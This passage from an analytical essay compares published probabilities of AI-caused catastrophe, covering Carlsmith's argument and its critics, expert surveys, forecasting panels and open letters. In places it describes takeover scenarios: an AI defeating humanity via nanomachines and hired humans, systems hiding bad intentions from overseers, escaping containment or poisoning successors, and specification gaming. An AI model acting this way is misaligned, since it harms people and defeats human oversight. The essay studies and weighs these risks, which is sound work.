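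If we take feasibility as given, the remaining credences in Carlsmith's original breakdown multiply to about 8%, while Ord's figures imply about 20% once superhuman AI exists. Carlsmith was more confident than Ord that the relevant systems would arrive, but gave less than half Ord's probability of catastrophe if they did. The comparison is rough because they used different deadlines and described the systems differently.

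### Does multiplying premises bias the answer downward?

Some critics thought the format of Carlsmith's argument had lowered his estimate. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought it was far higher.

Soares used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. The premises are that APS systems become feasible, that aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive, and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering people. Carlsmith's credences are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares gave roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

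Nearly all of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about alignment and control, with very little about whether the technology will arrive in time. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for feasibility and kept his own estimates for the rest, his total would rise only to about 6%. If he kept his own 65% for feasibility and adopted Soares's other two estimates, it would rise to about 59%.

Soares thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat humanity mainly by thinking well. For instance, it might design self-replicating nanomachines and hire people over the internet to make the first components. He also expects the relevant abilities to arrive suddenly, because a 90% complete design for a nanomachine doesn't have 90% of the effect of a working one. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start out poor and improve. The first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time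 before any could cross the Atlantic. He found it harder to tell a convincing story of an AI takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking ability. If he is right that dangerous abilities develop gradually, people will have failures to learn from while they can still correct them.

Soares also criticized the method. He thought his own 77% was probably too low, partly because he had produced it quickly and hadn't properly allowed for what he called the multi-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky had already warned against.

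The multiplication is sound, but the credences people put in can be wrong, and Carlsmith discusses three ways this can happen. One is that people may not properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone judging the damage premise should picture a world where dangerous systems are already much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive. If they picture today's world instead, their credence may be too low.

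People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities to anything. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get a combined probability above 73% from three premises, 53% from six or 35% from ten, however strong the evidence. The final estimate therefore depends partly on how many premises the argument is split into.

Catastrophe can happen even if a premise is false. A laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy a dangerous one by accident, even though nobody found deployment attractive. A system might also seek power without meeting Carlsmith's definition of APS. He accepts this and says his figures are lower bounds, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070.

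Eli Lifland, the forecaster who later criticized Amodei's essay, argued in a review of the report that its framing makes it hard to see how many people could cause a disaster. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider how likely a particular AI system is to disempower humanity. Lifland thought they should consider how likely the world is to reach a condition in which no developer will deploy such a system. He compared this to a strategy board game, where good players look for positions from which they can expect to win, rather than only trying to avoid losing on the next turn. With many developers, a small risk from each can add up. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system that would disempower everyone, the chance that at least one lost control would be 64%.

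Lifland's credences for the six premises multiplied to 30%. He kept Carlsmith's figures for feasibility and for whether disempowerment would be catastrophic, but raised the other four. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at around 35–40%.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a state where nobody deploys such systems, and that he could have emphasised this more. But he thought a broad focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including the misuse of well-behaved AI, dangers unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. Lifland answered that one could set those issues aside and still ask which conditions would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

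In the report itself, Carlsmith also defends multiplying the probabilities of premises. He argues that some outcomes require several things to happen, which an argument with few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide. He also argues that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, and again in positive terms, estimating the chance that each step towards disaster does not happen. The results agreed with his original 5%, but this is weak evidence because he had tried to make the numbers consistent and, as he says, was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

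I think the critics are right that a long chain of premises can push an estimate down, but the bias probably explains only part of their disagreement with Carlsmith. Soares and Lifland also multiplied premises, and they got 77% and 30% because each gave high credences where he thought the evidence justified them. They differed from Carlsmith mostly on how hard alignment would be and how likely people were to recover from a failure.

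### Bates and the 1.6% estimate

Bates, a health economist, thought that Carlsmith and his reviewers had paid too little attention to how uncertain each premise was. He wrote his essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents AGI. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that someone invents AGI and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

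Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the chosen answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same technique on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when some calculations suggest the galaxy should be full of them.

About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. One low answer is enough to make the whole product small, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the result.

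Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, and small numbers affect it much more than they affect an ordinary average. The ordinary average of the simulated risks was around 15%, close to the Future Fund's estimate.

The ordinary average is the right one to use when deciding how likely catastrophe is. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the geometric mean is 2%, but your overall credence in catastrophe should be 10.1%, because the 20% case alone contributes 10 percentage points. Bates concedes that people could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. He says his main point is that the spread of risks matters more than any single summary, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

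His simulation also treats the answers to different steps as unrelated, and he warns that the method is very sensitive to this assumption. A respondent who thinks alignment is hard may also think a misaligned AI would be hard to contain. The simulation combines one person's answer on alignment with another's on containment, so it produces fewer cases where every answer is high. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Related answers might explain part of that gap, though respondents may also have been thinking of routes that the questions left out.

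Bates calls 1.6% the best estimate of the risk, but he acknowledges that it reflects the beliefs of people interested in AI, with his adjustment applied. It is therefore closer to a survey result than to a personal credence such as Carlsmith's. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's 5% accounts for the possibility that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070.

### Survival stories

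*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) first presents a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four ways humanity might survive, each of which would make one of the premises false.

Cappelen and his co-authors compare four ways humanity could survive AI to layers of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if it finds a hole in every layer. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

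Cappelen and his co-authors raise a different difficulty for each account of how humanity might survive. The money and talent going into AI count against a technical plateau, and a ban would require worldwide agreement to give up something every country wants. Powerful systems might come into conflict with people over scarce resources or because people try to control them. The more powerful the systems become, the more reliable oversight has to be. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that calling a particular disaster story speculative doesn't explain how humanity will survive, so they want people who dismiss the danger to say which account they expect to come true and how they would answer the objection to it.

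They use the taxonomy to produce rough estimates of p(doom), which depend on the probability one gives to each story. If *p*₁ is the chance of a technical plateau, *p*₂ the chance of a ban if there is no plateau, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ the chances that alignment and then oversight succeed when everything before them has failed, then

P(doom) = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × (1 − *p*₄).

If each story has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is about 6%, close to Carlsmith's result. If each has a 20% chance, it rises to 41%. A probability below 1% would require about 68% confidence in every story.

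Cappelen and his co-authors argue that ruling out any significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in the survival stories. Whether 68% confidence is unreasonable depends on the conditions attached. A person might think oversight will probably work, yet be much less sure that it would work against extremely powerful systems that already have destructive goals. The layers may also fail together. For example, if AI systems hide bad intentions well, overseers will miss them and governments will see less reason for a ban.

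This is still a product of several probabilities, so reluctance to give high ones can bias it too. Someone who never puts a layer's chance of failure above 90% can't get more than 66% from four layers. Carlsmith's estimate is too low if he misses a route to disaster, whereas Cappelen and his co-authors' estimate is too high if they miss a way to survive. It would make sense to use both methods and see how far apart the answers are.

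Even then, the results would need careful labelling. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count humanity as not surviving if it dies out, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count losing only political control to AI systems that leave people largely free in private, though that could count as disempowerment in Carlsmith's argument. They also look a few thousand years ahead, whereas he stops at 2070. In reply to a critic who defended the alignment story, they said that over such a period even nation states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. A p(doom) from their method could therefore be much higher than Carlsmith's even if they agreed with him about the next fifty years.

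### Hadshar's evidence review

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) covers much of the same argument as Carlsmith, focusing on the evidence that AI systems will develop the wrong goals and seek power because of them. Hadshar worked for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In an appendix, she matches the claims she uses to Carlsmith's premises one by one, but she leaves out his credences and gives no overall probability of her own.

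Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, where an AI system satisfies the literal wording of its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. One system, trained to win points in a boat-racing game, learned to circle and crash repeatedly because this scored more than finishing the race. In a more harmful case, a healthcare system used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than they were.

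Hadshar found weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the AI still went to the corner. Hadshar notes that researchers can observe only the behaviour, so they cannot easily tell whether such a system has learned a wrong goal or just a crude habit.

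She thought the theoretical arguments for power-seeking were strong but found no convincing example of a deployed AI system seeking power. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive" and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it didn't exist.

This verbal likelihood is very broad and rules out little besides near-certainty in either direction. Someone could accept it and put the risk at 2% or at 60%. Hadshar concentrated on misalignment and power-seeking and did not systematically review when capable systems would arrive or whether people could stop them. She would have needed credences for those questions as well to give a probability of catastrophe. One of the six researchers she interviewed put numbers on the reasons for concern, giving perhaps 60% of the weight to theory and 40% to examples, but admitted to "pulling this out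 of the air a little bit".

Her review separates claims supported by many documented cases from claims that rest mainly on theory. Carlsmith's credences can't show this difference, because a credence of 40% could summarise a hundred experiments or a hunch. Carlsmith does tell readers how much each claim matters to the conclusion.

### Disputing one premise at a time

When an estimate is broken into premises, a critic can reject one of them without producing a complete rival forecast. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematical versions of the thesis, and Hadshar counted such proofs among the reasons to take power-seeking seriously. Thorstad raises five challenges to these proofs and applies the challenges to two models, including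 one by Alexander Turner and colleagues that Hadshar cites.

A reader convinced by Thorstad can recalculate Carlsmith's estimate. Whether AI systems tend to seek power matters most to the premise about alignment difficulty, since a system without that tendency is easier to make safe. If the reader lowers their credence in that premise from 40% to 20% and leaves the others unchanged, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. Another reader could keep 40% because they think the theorems were never strong evidence.

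Breaking an estimate down can also show where groups disagree. In Bates's survey, multiplying the self-described experts' answers gave 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for all respondents. The largest gap on any single step was over whether a misbehaving AI could go on to disempower humanity, which experts put at 75.9% on average and all respondents at 57%. Bates concluded that anyone trying to persuade non-experts should focus on why such a system would be hard to contain, because non-experts already agreed that alignment would be difficult.

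Carlsmith thought that numbers would make disagreements like these more productive than phrases such as "significant risk". Reviewers of his report received a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, with instructions to give rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible" and "unlikely". Because Soares gave three numbers, readers can find where he disagreed with Carlsmith by doing a few lines of arithmetic. They can't do this with Hubinger's "over 10%" from September 2026. He may expect dangerous AI very soon, think that alignment is especially hard, or doubt that governments would react in time, so evidence that changes a reader's mind about his figure might have nothing to do with his reasons for giving it.

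## Surveys and forecasting panels

An author can mention a probability of catastrophe without endorsing it by quoting a survey. Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists, forecasters and people who work on AI safety how likely an AI catastrophe is. The median answers range from 0.38% to 25%, and much of that variation comes from whom the researchers asked and what outcome they described.

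The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the average, and a few very high answers can pull it far above the median. If nine people answer 2% and one answers 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%.

### Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the survey that Bostrom had already quoted in *Superintelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

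Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Given that assumption, the mean probability of existential catastrophe was 18%. Müller and Bostrom set no deadline and published no median for this question.

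Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome as about one in three. That figure includes 13 percentage points for outcomes that are only bad on balance, so anyone who quotes it in a warning about extinction nearly doubles the relevant number, which is the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

The 18% mean depends heavily on who replied. The mean was 24% among people from the general-intelligence conferences and 18% among those from the philosophy conference, but only 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. Attendees of the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, sent 115 of the 170 replies. Giving the four groups equal weight would lower the overall mean to 14%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom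 pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, too few to tell whether non-respondents thought differently.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the research group Hadshar worked for, has run the largest series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to its *FAQ*. One question closely follows Müller and Bostrom's in asking respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, but it describes the worst as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median probability for that outcome was 5% in the first round. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the same median for the 738 respondents of 2022. Because extinction is only an example, respondents must decide which other disasters are bad enough to include.

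In 2022, AI Impacts also began asking directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents received different versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2023.

| Year | Cause named in the question | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
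| 2022 | Future AI advances | None | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On the version of the question that asked about future AI advances with no deadline, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

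The team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, fewer than 4% of those invited. People who didn't respond may be more worried than those who did, less worried or about the same. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed.

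### Wording, deadlines and averages

The 2023 results show how much a headline can depend on the version of the question. Respondents gave a higher mean probability to extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI (19.4%) than to extinction caused by AI advances (16.2%), and the median was twice as high. The first probability should be lower, because extinction caused by a failure to control AI is also caused by AI advances. If AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance). The question about control also got the higher probability in 2022. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

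Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The answers don't show whether respondents thought nearly all the danger would come within a century or paid little attention to the deadline, though either is possible.

The reported probability can depend heavily on whether the mean or the median is used. For the question about AI advances with no deadline, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%, and a journalist can truthfully report either. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. The mean is the probability someone would assign if they treated every respondent as equally likely to be right, but it does not describe a typical researcher.

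There is a similar choice of figures in the latest round. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median rose so sharply partly because many people seem to answer in round numbers. In 2024, 51% of respondents across all three versions gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%.

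Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction questions. AI Impacts says it often asks about a topic in different ways as a check, and in a post quoted by DailyAI it called the 2023 answers consistent. They are consistent in that no version produced a median as low as 0.1% or as high as 60%. But every version asked for a probability in much the same form, so comparing them can't show whether that form affected the answers.

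An experiment in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, suggests that the format of a question can greatly affect the answers. When the organisers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. When they asked other people for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them might be weaker, but it isn't necessarily zero.

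People also answer differently when the question doesn't mention extinction. Portfolio mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already visible.

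### How 48% reached a campaign page

In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The 48% figure comes from a question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. It includes everyone who put at least 10% on "extremely bad", so it would include someone with no opinion who split the total evenly and put 20% on each outcome. On the website, the result introduces a collection of remarks by prominent scientists.

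The 48% is a share of respondents, not the probability of extinction. Those respondents did not necessarily expect extinction, since someone who gave 10% thought a less terrible outcome nine times as likely. The figure excludes everyone who did not respond to the invitation. The question had no deadline, was conditional on the machines being built, and covered any outcome a respondent considered comparable to extinction. The same answers produced a median of 5%, which sounds much less alarming.

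The campaign page keeps the threshold and the "e.g.", but it calls the respondents "attendees" of two conferences. AI Impacts surveys people who have written papers. The 48% is a reported number, and in a footnote the website's authors object to assigning a single p(doom) because the probability depends on how society responds.

Other writers have reported the results of these surveys less carefully. Gizmodo wrote that the 2023 survey "says there's a 5% chance" that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, which omits disempowerment and presents the median answer as a finding about the actual risk. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported the share of respondents who gave at least 10% as the share who gave more than 10%, and described the outcome as "catastrophic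 outcomes". AI Impacts also wrote "over 10%" in its own post. The difference between "at least" and "over" matters because people who answer in round numbers often choose exactly 10%.

Two different figures of 48% are also easy to confuse. The 48% in *ARCHES* is the share of respondents who wanted society to give research on minimising AI risks a higher priority, which they could want without thinking extinction had a 10% chance.

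Sources sometimes repeat a probability but change the outcome it refers to. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Ord for a probability of human extinction of about one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points, but Ord's estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks over several rounds and gave 18 of them each a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things continue as usual. "Catastrophic" here means roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* printed this definition, but set the figure beside Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans as though it were a less alarming estimate of the same danger.

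The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one result from its own panel of AI experts as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened. The institute corrected the report after readers complained.

### Forecasters, safety leaders and a lecture audience

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone. The participants included specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events a few years ahead. Many of them read background material and debated the risks before giving final answers. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction by 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%.

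The experts' 3% is not far from the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, considering that the experts were forecasting a narrower outcome with a deadline. Superforecasters were much less worried, but their records may not be a good guide here. It is easy to check whether someone's "75%" forecasts come true three times in four, but a similar check on "one in a million" would take millions of forecasts.

In March 2026, the mean forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*.

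People who work on these dangers give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. These figures are best read as the views of those attendees, because few people would join the field if they thought the risk was negligible, and several critics complained that the guest list favoured one circle of thinkers.

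The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's remained.

People who have chosen to hear a warning can give even higher probabilities. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026 where Soares presented the argument of his book. They used the AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

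The added assumption told people to set aside most of the laws and treaties that might prevent a disaster. Kestin and Soares also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges, four above 40% and only one below 5%. They list the assumption, the ranges and the self-selected audience among the reasons not to compare their results directly with those of AI researchers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates after the event. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

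### Estimates from AI systems

In 2026 researchers began to publish AI-generated estimates of AI risk. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) project. In a *Financial Times* column in September, Tim Harford explained that its AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of the world's population. One advantage is that people can check the forecasts against the smaller disasters, which nobody could do after an extinction.

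AIRO's forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Extinction would involve more than a billion deaths, so these estimates imply that the chance of extinction by 2050 is also under 5%. That is incompatible with Hubinger's figure of over 10% within a decade. Harford doubts that swapping such numbers is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI.

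In November, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about future AI advances, word for word and with no deadline (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among human researchers in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

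This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much of the same human writing. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, including published polls. Citing the models as independent support for the surveys might count the same opinions twice. AIRO could have the same problem if its forecasters rely on published estimates.

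The models' median happens to equal the human median from December 2024, but half the models came out before March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published that result. The models are more likely to have taken the 10% figure from older surveys and the many public remarks that use it. Kauk also found that more expensive models tended to give higher estimates, about 7% at the cheap end and 13% at the expensive end. Price is only a rough guide to capability, and the study can't show whether the more expensive models' answers were better reasoned.

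### Why the count leaves surveys out

When a questionnaire has a space for a percentage, everyone who completes it gives a number. Counting surveys as warnings would therefore reflect questionnaire design more than how often people volunteer a probability when they warn the public. Many respondents also aren't warning anyone. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter put the risk at 1% or less, according to figures Hanania quotes.

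Whether survey respondents give probabilities or verbal answers depends on the questionnaire. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, some of whom answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered called the risk "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial".

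Some survey respondents decline to give a probability even when asked. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others considered the risk low, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate. A median of the estimates would leave out this third group, even if its members were worried.

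## Open letters and joint statements

Survey respondents can each give a different answer, but everyone who signs an open letter must accept the same text. Between January 2015 and September 2026, scientists, executives and employees of AI companies signed eight well-known joint texts about where AI is heading. Four mention extinction as a possible outcome, and none includes a probability for it in the main text.

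### Two letters from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the first of these letters in January 2015. Its signers, who included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls", but didn't mention extinction.

A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter. It discussed the chance that researchers would build AI able to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and noted that estimates varied widely but that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible. Although this claim was about the technology and not about catastrophe, it shows that people with very different estimates can agree that a chance is not negligible without stating a number.

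In March 2023 the institute published a much more demanding letter, in which Bengio, Russell, Musk and thousands of others asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Replacement could mean extinction, but the signers didn't use that word, and a rhetorical question commits them to even less than a statement that something "could" happen. The letter gave no probability and was precise only about the length of the pause. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

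### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

All three of those executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later. The 22-word statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signers did not ask any company to stop doing anything.

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, along with Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig. Others included leading developers of AlphaGo and the GPT models, professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Leaders from Meta had not signed. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent a week later, hundreds of people from more than two dozen countries had signed, including some from China and Russia.

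Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies but shared a general concern about powerful AI. He thought a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. In their LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers wrote that they hoped to bring the danger "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming eccentric. They also wanted to open up discussion of AI's most severe risks and draw public and international attention to them.

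In the newsletter, separately from the statement, the organisers supported proposals to make AI developers legally liable for harm and to ensure that people could override an AI system's decisions. Signatories did not have to agree with these proposals.

Hendrycks's reported explanation is about risks and remedies, not probabilities. The same reasoning would also be a reason to leave out a number, since experts disagree at least as much about probabilities, but he is not on record as saying he considered and rejected one.

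### What "alongside" claims

Signers of the sentence must think that AI could cause extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that governments should treat this as one of their main tasks. They need not have a view on when extinction might happen, whether misuse or loss of control would cause it, or how likely it is.

Dangers ranked together as priorities can differ in probability, because priority also depends on how much harm each would do. Suppose someone expects pandemics to kill 20 million people this century and gives AI a 0.25% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths from AI is also 20 million, so by that measure the two dangers deserve equal priority. For someone who puts the AI risk at 50%, the expected number is four billion, 200 times as many. Both could sign the statement, although the more worried one might find its wording very mild.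 Toby Ord signed it, and his figures in *The Precipice* make an existential catastrophe from AI a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear war.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This headline compares the size of the two risks, whereas the signers had compared only their priority. The only percentage in the press release, 61%, is the share of Americans in a poll who believed that AI threatened humanity's future, not a probability of disaster.

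Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, had second thoughts within days. After newspapers reported that experts had warned of extinction, he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed that risk. When he signed, he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and had taken the sentence to mean that AI was a serious danger but no reason to panic. He presumably would not have signed a text that put the chance of extinction at 10%. Omitting a probability helped the organisers get his signature, but it also made the signature weaker evidence of concern about extinction than it appeared to be.

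One reader of the LessWrong announcement cited Schneier's case as proof that a petition was the wrong format, and thought a survey of the probability each signatory assigned to various risks would have had more impact. The reader also wanted the organisers to disclose which signatories had taken money from Open Philanthropy or related funders. Another reader complained that the statement stopped just short of acknowledging a "nontrivial probability" of extinction.

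The first complaint seems right that readers would have learned more from a table of estimates. It would have shown whether the typical signatory had 1% or 50% in mind and exposed Schneier's misunderstanding before publication. The organisers were already confirming signatures by email or personal contact, so they could have asked for an estimate then. But some people would have left the space blank or refused to sign, and journalists would probably have written about the average estimate rather than the priority.

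### Texts that name extinction as a possibility

A year later, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science*. The 2023 statement was one sentence long, while this paper ran to several pages and explained how companies might irreversibly lose control of AI systems that act on their own. It warned that unchecked progress "could" end in an enormous loss of life and in the marginalization or extinction of humanity. It proposed that companies and public funders devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, but it gave no probability for the dangers it described.

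In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its short preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This condition puts the burden of proof on developers. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% can both demand a consensus on safety before anyone proceeds, and the statement doesn't specify how small the remaining risk would have to be.

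Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were among the 22 people who wrote a longer paper in September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI systems may soon do most or all of the research that goes into building better AI systems, and that years of progress might then take months. One danger is that people would understand less and less of the research, while flawed systems could "poison" the development of their successors or escape from the computers meant to contain them. Such a loss of control could "potentially" lead to several catastrophes, the most extreme being "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The paper cites the *Science* paper for this, and seven of its writers also co-wrote that one.

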